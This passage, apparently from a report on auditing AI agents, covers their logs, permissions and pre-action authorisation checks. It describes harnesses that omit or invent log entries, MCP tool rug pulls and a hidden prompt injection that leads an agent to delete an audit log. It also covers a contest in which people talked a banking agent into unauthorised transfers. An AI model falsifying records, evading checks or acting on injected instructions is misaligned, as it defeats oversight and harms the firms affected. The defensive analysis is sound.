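Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the genuine records as suspect. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by refining the alterations until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both side by side. Newer models may do better, but they cannot recover an entry that the harness left out without a trace.

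Omissions seem harder to spot than inventions. When the researchers asked Claude whether aider's records were faithful, it doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. It doubted all 14 with the invented sentence, which reported a test run that had left no output in the record. All three models also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that were corroborated by something other than the agent's own words. An assessor who has a model read the logs should not rely on the model's judgment that the evidence is independent.

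Dai and colleagues then added a system outside the agent's control that kept its own ledger of the same events. It logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Software compared this ledger with the harness's record. Entries found only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and entries found only in the harness's record had been invented or rewritten.

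In the main test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for invented or rewritten entries flagged none of the 84 clean records, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped calls. When the researchers compared 199 clean records with ledgers from the wrong runs, the software flagged every one, which shows that the rules were not too lenient to flag anything.

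An earlier test shows why it helps to set the rules before reading the records. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. After they read the records and added more exemptions, it flagged one clean record.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to slip one false entry into each of 100 records, in two rounds of 50. The original rules caught all 65 attempts that added new text and missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. The researchers fixed this after the first round, and the repaired rules caught all 50 attempts in the second.

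A ledger of model traffic is not enough if the harness also falsifies what it sends to the model. In another experiment, a modified harness changed failed test results to passes before the model received them, so the false results appeared in both the harness's record and the logged traffic. The process log still contained the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change, and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs. For an access assessment, this is a reason to prefer a second record of the effect itself, such as the gateway's log of a delivered email, over a second copy of the agent's messages.

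These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the experiments assumed that whoever ran the ledger was honest. The researchers could partly check this because the model's provider keeps its own copies of calls. All 708 copies from the main test matched the ledger exactly, but for two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. In the main test, the harness's only network connection went through the logging system. An agent that sends email and uses outside services needs more connections, and each one needs a record. None of these records would show whether anyone had authorised an action, so the assessor would still need the grant log.

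### Receipts from the services an agent uses

The service that receives an agent's call could also keep the second record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service sign a receipt for each call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and post it to a public append-only log. The company running the agent could not forge a receipt without the service's key. This would suit a customer whose agent runs on someone else's computers.

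An owner can verify every receipt they receive and still not know whether any are missing. If the public log holds twenty receipts and its operator returns only ten, all ten will pass every check. The owner could download and search the whole log, or services could publish to several logs, so that one dishonest operator could not hide a receipt. Even then, an agent that acts without calling a participating service would leave no receipt, and a service that colludes with the agent's operator could sign a false one. The main obstacle is adoption, because services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera put adoption at zero in 2026.

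Zhao recommends that a company name a second writer for every type of consequential action and routinely compare that writer's record with the agent's log. For now, most companies will have to get the second record from sources they already have, such as a mail gateway or a payment provider's statements.

### Cost and privacy

A model's response often takes several seconds, so the time needed to record each call is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. The logging system that Dai and colleagues built added about 1 millisecond to a typical call. Figuera's receipts each take about 0.45 milliseconds to compute, not counting the time to send them to the public log, and take up less than half a kilobyte. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each tool call and signs a record of it.

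Storage adds more overhead than computing. The ledger in Dai and colleagues' main test needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, but it used 2.78 times because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. Someone also has to write comparison rules for each log format and investigate the mismatches, and this work may well cost more than the computing.

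Privacy is a harder problem, because a second record is another place from which sensitive data can leak. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is an attractive target because it may contain the whole task, personal data the agent retrieved and details of its tokens. *Soei* (2026) found strings that looked like passwords or keys in the raw records of 16 out of 45 agent sessions. Agents had repeated secrets in their own messages and passed them into commands. A ledger that filtered the same records before storing them contained no such strings and took up a fifth of the space, although a search for known patterns cannot find a secret that doesn't match one.

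Hash-chaining protects a log's integrity but makes it hard to remove someone's personal data, because deleting the data breaks the chain. The data may therefore stay in the log for years. Encrypting it helps only partly, because whoever holds the key can still read it. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that the key holder for an audit log is usually the party under audit.

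A company can store a hash in place of a sensitive value and disclose the value later if an assessor needs it, as *Mandato* proposes. The hash should also cover a random string that the company keeps secret. Otherwise, if the value is an email address, anyone with a list of likely addresses could hash each one and look for a match.

The simplest protection is to record less. Zhao advises keeping only the fields needed for the verdict in a second record, and limiting who can read it and how long the company stores it. For P-7, the gateway needs to record the time, the sending program, the recipient and the attachment's hash, but not the text of the email. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests giving each reader a different view, so that an auditor sees policy versions and credential scopes while a person affected by an action sees only what concerns them.

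Recording less limits what a company can later prove. If it adopts a policy about what its emails may say, a log without their text cannot show whether past emails would have met it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not resolved the conflict between keeping detailed records and complying with privacy laws that require companies to minimise the data they hold. A sensible compromise is probably to keep second records only for actions with serious consequences, such as external emails, payments and deletions, and to choose the fields after deciding which claims the company wants to be able to prove.

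## What a review at one point in time misses

Even with complete and accurate records, a permission review describes only the day on which it takes place. The argument that this is not enough for AI agents has four premises:

1. A reviewer sees only the permissions that exist on the day of the review.
2. Permissions change between reviews.
3. Permissions that fit the agent's task also allow harmful actions.
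4. A reviewer finds a problem only after the harm has happened.

A review of an agent's permissions on a single day can miss improper access the agent had on other days. Better records can largely fix this. But an agent can also do harm with permissions that are appropriate all year, and an audit may find the harm only after it has happened. Preventing that harm requires checking the action itself.

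### The chance of seeing a grant

Suppose a company reviews permissions every T days, and a grant that lasts L days starts at a random time. The wait until the next review is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and T. The grant is still in force at the review if the wait is shorter than L, so the probability that a reviewer can see it is

min(1, L/T).

Under 90-day reviews, a two-hour grant has a probability of 2/2,160, or about 0.09%. Reviewing more often helps surprisingly little with grants this short.

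| | Review every 90 days | Every 7 days | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing a 2-hour grant | 0.09% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Chance of seeing a 1-day grant | 1.1% | 14% | 100% |
| Chance of seeing a 30-day grant | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Average time a lasting excess grant stands before a review | 45 days | 3.5 days | 12 hours |

A lasting grant is always present at the next review, but by then it has been in place for T/2 on average, where T is the time between reviews. The reviewer still has to recognise it as excessive, and the company then needs time to remove it.

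If a grant's lifetime L is shorter than the review interval T, the grant stands for an average of L − L²/(2T) before it expires or is reviewed. An unnecessary 30-day grant therefore stands for 25 days on average under quarterly reviews. The reviews shorten that time by only five days on average, so it depends mainly on the expiry date.

Starting at a random time also matters, because a reviewer who always exports permissions at 10 a.m. will never see a grant that an overnight job holds only from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m.

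A grant log records temporary access that a single check of an agent's settings can miss. Suppose an agent receives a two-hour grant every working day, or about 64 in a quarter. A reviewer who checks the settings at a random moment has about a 6% chance of finding a grant in force. A reviewer who reads the quarter's grant log can examine all 64, provided the log is complete. Because the log covers more than one day, an auditor can report on a period as well as a date.

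### Access that changes while the settings stay the same

A grant log records changes to an agent's grants, but an agent can gain access to new material without a new grant. Suppose the law firm's document agent has access to one matter folder, and in April a paralegal saves a confidential settlement memo there. The agent can now read the memo, although its configuration and grant log have not changed.

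Group membership has a similar effect. If the agent's service account belongs to a litigation group, and an administrator gives that group access to 60 more folders, the agent gets that access too. An agent that acts for a lawyer also gains any access the lawyer gets on becoming a partner.

An agent can also end up with excess access when its permissions stay the same but it needs less access than before. For example, it no longer needs a matter's folder once the firm closes the matter. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for withdrawing them dynamically, letting them expire or auditing whether the authority behind an action was current. An agent can therefore keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed.

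Tools change as well. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service creates a new disclosure, even if its name and arguments stay the same. According to *ETDI* (2025), programs that get tools from MCP servers typically don't fetch and check a tool's definition again after the user approves it. A malicious provider can exploit this by offering a harmless tool, waiting for approval and then changing what it does, an attack known as a rug pull.

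A reviewer who compares version numbers may miss such a change. In a test described in *ProbeID* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 MCP servers and compared the responses with those from the first day. From day 22 onwards, seven tools behaved differently, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. The changes were not necessarily harmful. The researchers excluded another tool, which lists the directories it may access, because its answer changed after a rename on their own computer.

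Public registries of tools don't fill this gap. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers listed in the MCP registry. The registry keeps versions of each server's description, package identifiers and network addresses, but not of its tool definitions, so it doesn't record changes in what a tool does.

An approval can stay in force after the thing approved has changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories about agent products that had produced lasting effects beyond what an approval or policy allowed. In five, the approval stayed in force after a change to a script, a file path, a configuration entry or a policy. In the other 12, the product did more than the approval covered, without any such change. The researchers selected the advisories by strict rules, so these numbers don't indicate how common either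 fault is.

Continuous monitoring can catch this drift sooner. A firm can recalculate each agent's effective permissions every night, record changes to groups and shared folders, and resend test requests to its tools. An hourly monitor can detect a lasting excess permission after about 30 minutes on average, compared with 45 days for quarterly reviews. The monitor has to cover the agent and also the staff directory, file store and tool servers, where the changes happen.

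In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), Bharti tested whether reviewers could save effort by rechecking servers according to their history of changes. Over 89 days on the MCP registry, this method missed too many of the rewritten descriptions. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that in this study, 8.6% of 19,099 servers rewrote their descriptions, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Bharti instead recommends tying each check to the exact content examined and also sweeping the whole registry.

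With enough effort, a company can know what an agent was able to do at almost any time. It can use monitoring to address the premise about change, just as it can use grant logs to address the premise about the day of the review.

### Predicting whether a right can leak

A reviewer might try to avoid constant monitoring by studying the rules for changing access. Suppose that at the law firm any member of a project group may add another member, and the owner of a folder may share it with any project group. Today the agent belongs to no group and cannot open the merger folder, but it could if a member added it to a group and the owner shared the folder with that group. If the reviewer could show that no sequence of permitted steps would give the agent access to the folder, a single review would cover the future as well.

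Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every access-control system. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. In an assessor's verdict, "undecidable" means instead that the records are too incomplete to support a conclusion.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. A command may require certain rights to be present before it makes its changes. A command leaks a right if it puts that right into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right.

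Leaks are often legitimate, as when someone shares a file. An administrator could also give the agent almost any access, which would make every system trivially unsafe. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before asking whether a system is safe, so that the answer covers only the leaks that the remaining subjects could cause.

The proof constructs an access-control system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each subject represents one cell of the machine's memory tape and "owns" the subject that represents the next cell. A subject's rights over itself represent the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state. For each step the machine can take, a command makes the matching change to the table, creating a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The right that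 represents the machine's final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict whether this will happen for every Turing machine, so none can decide safety for every access-control system.

The result depends on how freely the commands can change the table, and several restricted models do have an algorithm:

- *One change per command.* Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for these systems, but considered them too restricted to model interesting ones.
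- *No new subjects or objects.* The question is decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete, which means that the worst cases are probably impractical to compute.
- *Lipton and Snyder's model.* Shortly afterwards, Lipton and Snyder described a more restricted system in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, as *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (2013) recounts.
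- *The Graham-Denning scheme.* In discretionary access control, owners decide who may use their files. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a myth that safety is undecidable in all such systems, and give an algorithm for this one whose running time grows with the cube of the input size.

Safety can still be hard to check under modern standards. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied Next Generation Access Control, an American standard. They showed that if the possible users and resources are finite and each command makes only one change, safety is decidable but coNP-complete, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in every case. Their own algorithm is much faster than trying every possibility, but it comes close to its worst case when a system has many mutually exclusive roles, which companies use to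 prevent abuse, for example by not letting the same person prepare and authorise paychecks.

Harrison and colleagues caution that their result leaves open the possibility of proving that an individual system is safe. An assessor should therefore ask for the rules for changing access along with the current permissions, and look for short routes like the two steps above. A company can make safety easier to prove by stopping agents from creating accounts or passing on rights. Under Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, an agent's capabilities can only shrink during a task, so no sequence of steps within the task can add one.

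### Harmful actions within suitable permissions

Even if a company had perfect records of effective permissions and checked them every minute, its agents could still do harm with permissions they are supposed to have.

The document agent has to read its folder and email outside counsel. If the folder contains 400 documents and outside counsel should receive 30, the same two permissions also let the agent send the other 370. A reviewer would have no reason to object to either permission, because the task requires both. OpenAI's example of an agent that renewed a software subscription while processing invoices shows the same kind of problem, since every control permitted the payment.

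*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that approving a tool in advance is a weak safeguard because the agent has not yet chosen its calls. The circumstances of a case may also change. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that still has permission to bind a policy (commit to it) after the decision to bind it in one case has become invalid. The permission is still correct because the agent needs it for other cases.

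The best response is to narrow the permissions. The firm could sharply reduce the possible harm by moving the 30 documents into their own folder and allowing email to only one address. It should probably do this whatever other controls it has.

However, narrowing permissions can take away ones that an agent legitimately needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found this when testing a system that checks an agent's proposed permissions before a task begins and, if the rules prohibit two of them in combination, removes one. The paper suggests, but does not test, an alternative that blocks the agent only if it has used one of the two permissions and then tries to use the other.

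A firm can narrow permissions only so far before it also has to check individual actions. The folder of 30 documents might contain one that should go to outside counsel only after a court hearing. To prevent the agent from sending it early, the firm needs a grant that names the recipient, the document and the time. Such a grant amounts to a decision about a particular email, and it restrains the agent only if some system compares each email with the grant before delivery.

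### Findings that come after the harm

An assessor who read the law firm's grant log in April would correctly find that the document agent's email to press@example.net had violated the firm's policy, but by then the press would have had the attachment for a month. Zhao recommends that the firm's mail gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email. The gateway could have used the same grant log to stop this one.

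Reading logs faster helps less with agents than with people. Silverlock notes that companies tuned many of their controls to human speed. An agent with a database connection and internet access can read a table and send it out before such a control finishes sampling the traffic.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports an analysis by Parakhin of services that continue to accept a token until it expires. The number of unauthorised operations after a withdrawal grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute with a one-hour token could make up to 1,200 calls after someone withdraws its permission. If its permission must be reconfirmed after every 50 calls, it can make at most 50, however fast it works. Parakhin's analysis found that a limit of this kind reduced unauthorised operations 120-fold. The numbers are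 much larger on the timescale of reviews, since even one call a minute comes to 64,800 calls in 45 days.

A late finding may be good enough when the harm can be reversed. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, recover a mistaken payment or replace a leaked password. If an agent edits internal drafts and the system keeps every version, reading the log once a week may be enough, and stopping each edit for a check would waste time.

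How much a company can undo depends on how far an action has gone. Zhou and Zhang explain that withdrawing an agent's access to a data source blocks future reads but does not remove copies the agent has already made. It also does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted to another service, or recall information that a recipient already has.

The company also needs to know what an agent did before it can reverse the action. If a purchase request times out, the company may not know whether the purchase went through. Conventional software can repeat the request under the same identifier, so the service recognises the duplicate. An agent may instead revise its plan, split the order in two or switch to another supplier, and the service may treat the second attempt as a new purchase.

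Reversibility is therefore a sensible way to decide which actions to check in advance. External emails, payments that are hard to recover and deletions without a backup need a check before they happen. For most other actions, a good log and a tested recovery procedure may be enough.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, thieves stole data from hundreds of companies by using the access held by Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft. Salesloft's customers put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many had used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records.

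Google's investigators confirm that the attacker used compromised Drift tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attacker exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The investigators found that the problem did not stem from a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

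The security firm Mandiant traced the tokens' theft. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens from it.

Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August, then spent several days counting records and studying how the support system worked. On 17 August, between 11:11:56 and 11:15:18 UTC, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases, and less than half a minute later deleted the export job to hide the export. Cloudflare heard about the problem only on 23 August.

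The case does little to support the premise that permissions change. A quarterly review had about a 5% chance of falling within the four and a half days between the first login and the end of the export, and a reviewer on any of those days would have found the same approved integration as in July. The grant log would not have helped either, since the attacker used an existing grant.

The theft fits the other half of the argument much better, because someone other than the approved party used approved access, and the company learned of it after the data had gone. Cloudflare later reconstructed the attack from logs, despite the deleted job. Monitoring might have caught the unfamiliar logins in the days before the theft, but once the export began, there were less than three and a half minutes to stop it.

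Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens that customers had pasted into support requests, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. But it could not undo the theft of the contact details and correspondence in the same export.

A check at the moment of access stopped the attacker at Okta, an identity software company that also used Drift. The attacker tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account, but *The Salesloft incident* (2025), published by Okta, explains that the attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta could enforce this rule because genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses. According to CyberScoop, many companies lack such a rule because the work is manual and needs support from every vendor involved. From late October 2025, attackers stole and reused tokens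 from Gainsight, another business application, and Okta again avoided a breach.

Okta's rule checked where a request came from, not what it would do. The attacker had been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have got past the rule by sending requests from there. Stopping those requests would have required a check on the action, such as a rule against exporting every support case at once.

During a periodic review, a careful reviewer might well have questioned Drift's permissions months earlier. Cloudflare used Drift so that visitors could contact it, and it is hard to see why a chatbot for that purpose would need to export the text of every support case. The attacker also stole tokens for Drift's email integration, but narrow access limited the harm there, because the tokens could reach only the Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift.

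The thefts are also only indirect evidence about agents that misbehave. Investigators did not report any misbehavior by the AI model in Drift, and an outsider with the same tokens could have done the same damage if Drift had contained no AI. But token theft and agent misbehavior look alike to the company that granted the access, because in both cases a request made for a harmful purpose has a valid permission.

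### What periodic review still does well

Periodic reviews are good at finding access that has outlived its purpose. Sophos (2025) reported that its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down Drift and all Drift integrations in April 2025, so those connections were gone before the thefts began. According to BeyondMachines, the security company SpyCloud was no longer a Drift customer, but the stolen tokens still gave the attacker access to its Salesforce data. A reviewer who asked whether SpyCloud still needed the connection could have removed it. Leftover access of this kind usually lasts longer than the interval between reviews, so it will usually still be in force at the next review.

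Reviewers can also find permissions that the agent has never used. A check on each action won't reveal such a permission until the agent tries to use it, and a monitor that looks for changes won't flag one that has been too broad from the beginning. Removing an overly broad permission before the agent uses it limits the damage if another control fails.

People also need to review the rules themselves. Silverlock proposes that software regularly compare the permissions for each type of task with what agents did in past runs. If agents have completed many runs without using a permission, the software suggests removing it. If a refusal keeps causing legitimate work to fail, it may suggest a wider permission. A person decides in both cases, partly because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Approved changes apply only to future tasks, so an agent cannot widen its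 own access during a task by being refused often enough.

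## How authorisation before each action works

Pre-action authorisation checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs, and can stop it, as the law firm's mail gateway could have stopped the email to the press. It also keeps a decision log that records what the agent proposed, which policy applied and whether it allowed the call.

### The reference monitor

The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that some users might be hostile and could write programs to disable the controls that kept them from secret files. An AI agent that can run shell commands is in a similar position, even if nobody intends any harm.

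The study's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach protected data. It has to meet three requirements:

- *Always invoked.* Every access goes through the monitor. A mail gateway that checks grants achieves little if the agent can also send email through a private webmail account.
- *Tamper-resistant.* The programs under its control cannot change the monitor or its rules. An agent that can edit its own permission file fails this requirement.
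- *Small enough to verify.* People can examine and test the monitor thoroughly enough to be confident that it works. A few hundred lines of comparisons may qualify. A language model does not, because nobody can inspect its billions of parameters and establish what it will decide.

Anderson also warned that a system has little chance of becoming secure if its builders add security afterwards. Most checks for agents are added this way. A developer can attach Aegis, one of the systems described below, to an existing agent by adding two lines of code. This makes it easy to adopt, but those two lines run inside the program that the check is supposed to control.

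### Deciding and enforcing

A check has to decide whether the policy allows a call and block the call if it does not. Engineers often give these jobs to separate components, called the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, similarly separates the specification of who may do what from the mechanism that enforces it. SELinux, which enforces access rules inside the Linux operating system, also uses this separation.

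*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies authorisation before each action to agents that manage Kubernetes, software for running applications across many machines. For each call, a gateway between the agents and their tools sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a policy engine. The policy engine makes the decision and the gateway enforces it. The arguments are essential because a list of permitted tools cannot distinguish between calls to the same tool. For example, an agent may have a tool that sets how many copies of an application run. Setting the number to five is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the application down.

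With a separate policy engine, a company can change a rule without changing any agent, and an assessor can read the rules in one place. However, a call may still run after the engine correctly refuses it. Mellafe Zuvic's audit of agent frameworks found that a refusal returned by a LangChain callback does not reliably stop the call, and the Open Agent Passport, described below, connects to some agents through a LangChain callback. That connection may stop calls in some other way. To find out, an assessor should submit a forbidden call and confirm that it does not run, because a log entry marked "deny" does not prove that the call was stopped.

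One way to tie the two components together is to make the enforcement point demand proof of the decision. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a system in which the policy engine signs each permission, and the component that runs tools accepts only calls with a valid signature for exactly that action. The software first puts each request into a standard form, so that two requests for the same email produce the same hash even if their fields are in a different order. A permission for one email therefore cannot authorise another. (Fatmi works for the company that develops the system.)

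An assessor should also ask what happens when the policy engine is unavailable. A check that fails closed refuses every call until the engine is available again, while one that fails open allows every call. The Open Agent Passport fails closed by default. Operators can change this during development or migration, and the log records the change, so an assessor can look for a temporary setting that nobody reversed.

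### What a check can see

Where a check runs determines what it can prevent. Zhou and Zhang review systems that check the tool call itself, systems that interpret the call in terms of the application it affects, and systems that control the resulting requests, processes and files.

| Where the check runs | What it can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool, its arguments and often the user's request | What the tool does with the arguments, and actions that avoid the tool |
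| Application | The record or folder affected, and what would change | The reason for the action, and its effects elsewhere |
| Resource | The actual message, file or network request, whichever program sent it | The agent's task, and what the request means for the business |

The law firm's policy, P-7, shows why it matters where the check runs. When the document agent calls its email tool, it supplies a recipient and the location of a file. A check on the tool call can compare the recipient with the grant, but P-7 also depends on the attachment's hash. The check could compute the hash from the file, but the file might change before the tool attaches it. The gateway receives the attachment itself, so it can compute the hash of what will leave the firm.

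The gateway can also miss actions that the user didn't request. If a lawyer asked only for a summary and the agent decided to email the document as well, a check on the tool call could compare the email with the request, but the gateway would treat it as an ordinary message to an approved recipient.

OpenAI recommends enforcing authorisation separately at the affected resource. It also suggests asking about an agent's maximum completed effect, which is the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else must make an independent decision. Without a check on email, the document agent could send out everything it can read. With P-7 enforced at the gateway, it could email only attachments that a person had approved and any text it wrote in emails without attachments. The check would not limit what the agent reads, so the firm would still need to restrict which folders the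 agent can access.

### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport (OAP) is a published specification for checking tool calls, with software that implements it. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes how it works. Before each tool call, the harness pauses and sends the proposed call to the check. The check also reads the agent's passport, a signed credential that lists its capabilities and limits, and a policy pack, a versioned set of rules for one type of action, such as refunds. In the paper's notation,

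authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L),

where T is the tool call, P the passport, Π the policy pack, D the decision and L the log entry. The check goes through these steps in order:

1. *Agent status.* If the passport is not active, for example because someone suspended it, the check refuses the call.
2. *Capability.* If the passport does not list the capability that the call needs, such as making payments, the check refuses.
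3. *Matching policy.* The check looks for the policy pack for that capability, and refuses if there is none.
4. *Assurance level.* Each passport has a level that reflects how thoroughly someone has verified the identity behind the agent. The lowest level relies on the owner's own word, and the highest ones require government identification or financial records. If the level is below the policy's minimum, the check refuses.
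5. *Rules on arguments.* Each rule contains a condition, such as an amount above the agent's limit. If the condition is true, the check refuses.
6. *Escalation.* If the passport requires approval, the check refers the call to a person. The specification includes this step, but Uchibeke's software does not yet implement it, so developers have to build it themselves.
7. *Permission.* If nothing has stopped the call, the check allows it.

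The check signs a log entry for every call, including refused ones, containing the agent, tool, arguments, decision and time. The paper's list of fields does not include the policy version, but Fatmi's system records it, along with a hash of the system state information that the decision relied on.

The check applies fixed limits before it refers a call to a person, so nobody is asked to approve something the rules already forbid. This is safer than letting a person's approval override a limit, because people readily approve permission prompts.

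The check refuses a capability that the passport omits, but it allows an argument that no rule covers. The paper's sample refund policy has rules for the amount, the currency and the reason code, so a 50-dollar refund to the wrong customer would pass all three. An assessor should therefore compare the rules with the tool's full list of arguments and ask about any argument that no rule mentions.

### A 500-dollar payment and a 100-dollar limit

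Uchibeke gives the example of an agent that tries to charge 500 dollars when its limit is 100 dollars per transaction. If its passport is active, lists the payment capability and has a high enough assurance level, and a payment policy exists, the call passes the first four steps. At the fifth, the check refuses the call because the amount exceeds the limit. The payment never reaches the bank. The agent receives the reason, which it can pass on to the user, and the decision log gains a signed entry for the refused call.

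A sandbox restricts file and network access but does not check payment amounts, so it would not have stopped this payment if it allowed connections to the payment service.

A reviewer who examined the same agent's configuration the day before would have found the payment tool and, in the passport, the 100-dollar limit. They could reasonably have concluded that someone had set a limit, but not that the harness enforced it. The passport would look the same if nobody had connected the check to the harness, and in that case the 500 dollars would have gone out. A reviewer who read only the harness's tool list would have missed the limit. Neither file changes when the agent attempts a payment, so a review the day after would have given the same result.

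The configuration is evidence of the intended limit, and the decision log is evidence that the check applied it to a particular payment. The payment provider's statement can confirm that no money left the account. None of these records establishes that 100 dollars is the right limit, or that the agent needs to make payments at all.

Uchibeke proposes that standards bodies recognise pre-action authorisation as a separate category of control, with five requirements. An organisation would have to write a machine-readable policy for its agents' tool calls, enforce it before every call, independently of the model, issue verifiable credentials to its agents, keep a tamper-evident log of all decisions, and refuse any call without a valid decision. The check before each call would be compulsory, whereas AIUC-1 lets companies choose how to restrict tool calls.

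None of the five requirements concerns how strict the policy is, so a company could meet them all with a policy that allows almost everything. Uchibeke's own test shows what would happen under such a policy.

### The live test

APort, the company that Uchibeke founded, runs a public contest called Vault, in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. A language model handles the conversation, and OAP allows or blocks each transfer. The contest has five tiers, and beating the hardest wins 5,000 dollars. The paper compares the easiest tier with the hardest.

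| | Tier 1, permissive policy | Tier 5, restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Calls that reached the check | 586 | 1,911 |
| Calls that the check refused | 5 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

(In tier 1, the check allowed 581 calls. The other seven successes date from before APort had fully connected it.)

Both tiers ran the same check, so the test compares two policies, and the fall from 74.6% to zero does not measure the effect of adding a check. The tier 1 policy accepted any recipient and had high limits, so the check allowed almost everything. It stopped only five of the 200 failed attempts in tier 1, and in the rest the model apparently never proposed a transfer. To measure the effect of the check itself, a researcher would have to use the same policy in two groups, enforcing it in one and only describing it in the model's instructions in the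 other.

The meaning of the zero result depends on what the strict policy allowed, but the paper describes that policy in two ways. In one passage, the agent has no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars. In another, the policy permits transfers to approved recipients within set limits.

If the policy allowed no transfers, the check would have refused every one at the second step, however persuasive the attacker was. The zero would then be useful evidence that the check ran each time and that nobody found a way around it, but a bank could get the same protection by removing the transfer tool. If the policy allowed some transfers, the zero would be more impressive, because the check would have had to separate forbidden transfers from permitted ones.

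The reasons recorded for the refusals suggest that the policy allowed at least some actions. If the agent had no capabilities, every refusal should have carried the same code, "unknown capability". The check refused 1,911 calls in tier 5 but gave this reason only 1,453 times across all five tiers, so at least 458 of the tier 5 refusals had another reason. Malformed requests account for 150 of them, which leaves at least 308 unexplained. The policy may have permitted some transfers, APort may have changed it during the contest, or the software may have run its steps in a different order from the published algorithm.

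On either reading, the test does not show that the strict policy would be usable. It included no ordinary customers trying to make legitimate payments, so it could not measure how many of those payments the policy would have refused.

The attackers also limit what the result can show. If the 879 attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. But participants chose whether to take part and which tier to try, mostly relied on persuasion instead of attacking the software, and could not read the policy. Anderson judged break-in tests of military computers more harshly, arguing that if the testing team fails, the system's security is unknown.

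Uchibeke has a commercial interest in the result, because APort develops the software and ran the contest. The specification and software are public, so others can repeat the tests, and Uchibeke has promised to release the anonymised contest data.

The 1,911 refused calls in tier 5 may be the more informative result. The model proposed each of these calls, more than two per attempt, so its own judgement was evidently a poor safeguard here. The agent still made no unauthorised transfer, even when the attackers had persuaded the model.

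### Aegis and patterns of attack

OAP checks a call against what the particular agent may do, whereas Aegis mainly looks for signs that the call is an attack. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent summarising customer feedback. A hostile instruction hidden in the feedback leads the agent to send a database query that reads a table of users and then deletes the audit log.

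Aegis intercepts the call and first collects all the text in its arguments, including text nested up to 32 layers deep. It then compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as commands hidden in database queries and attempts to read password files. Finally, it applies any policies the company has written. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review.

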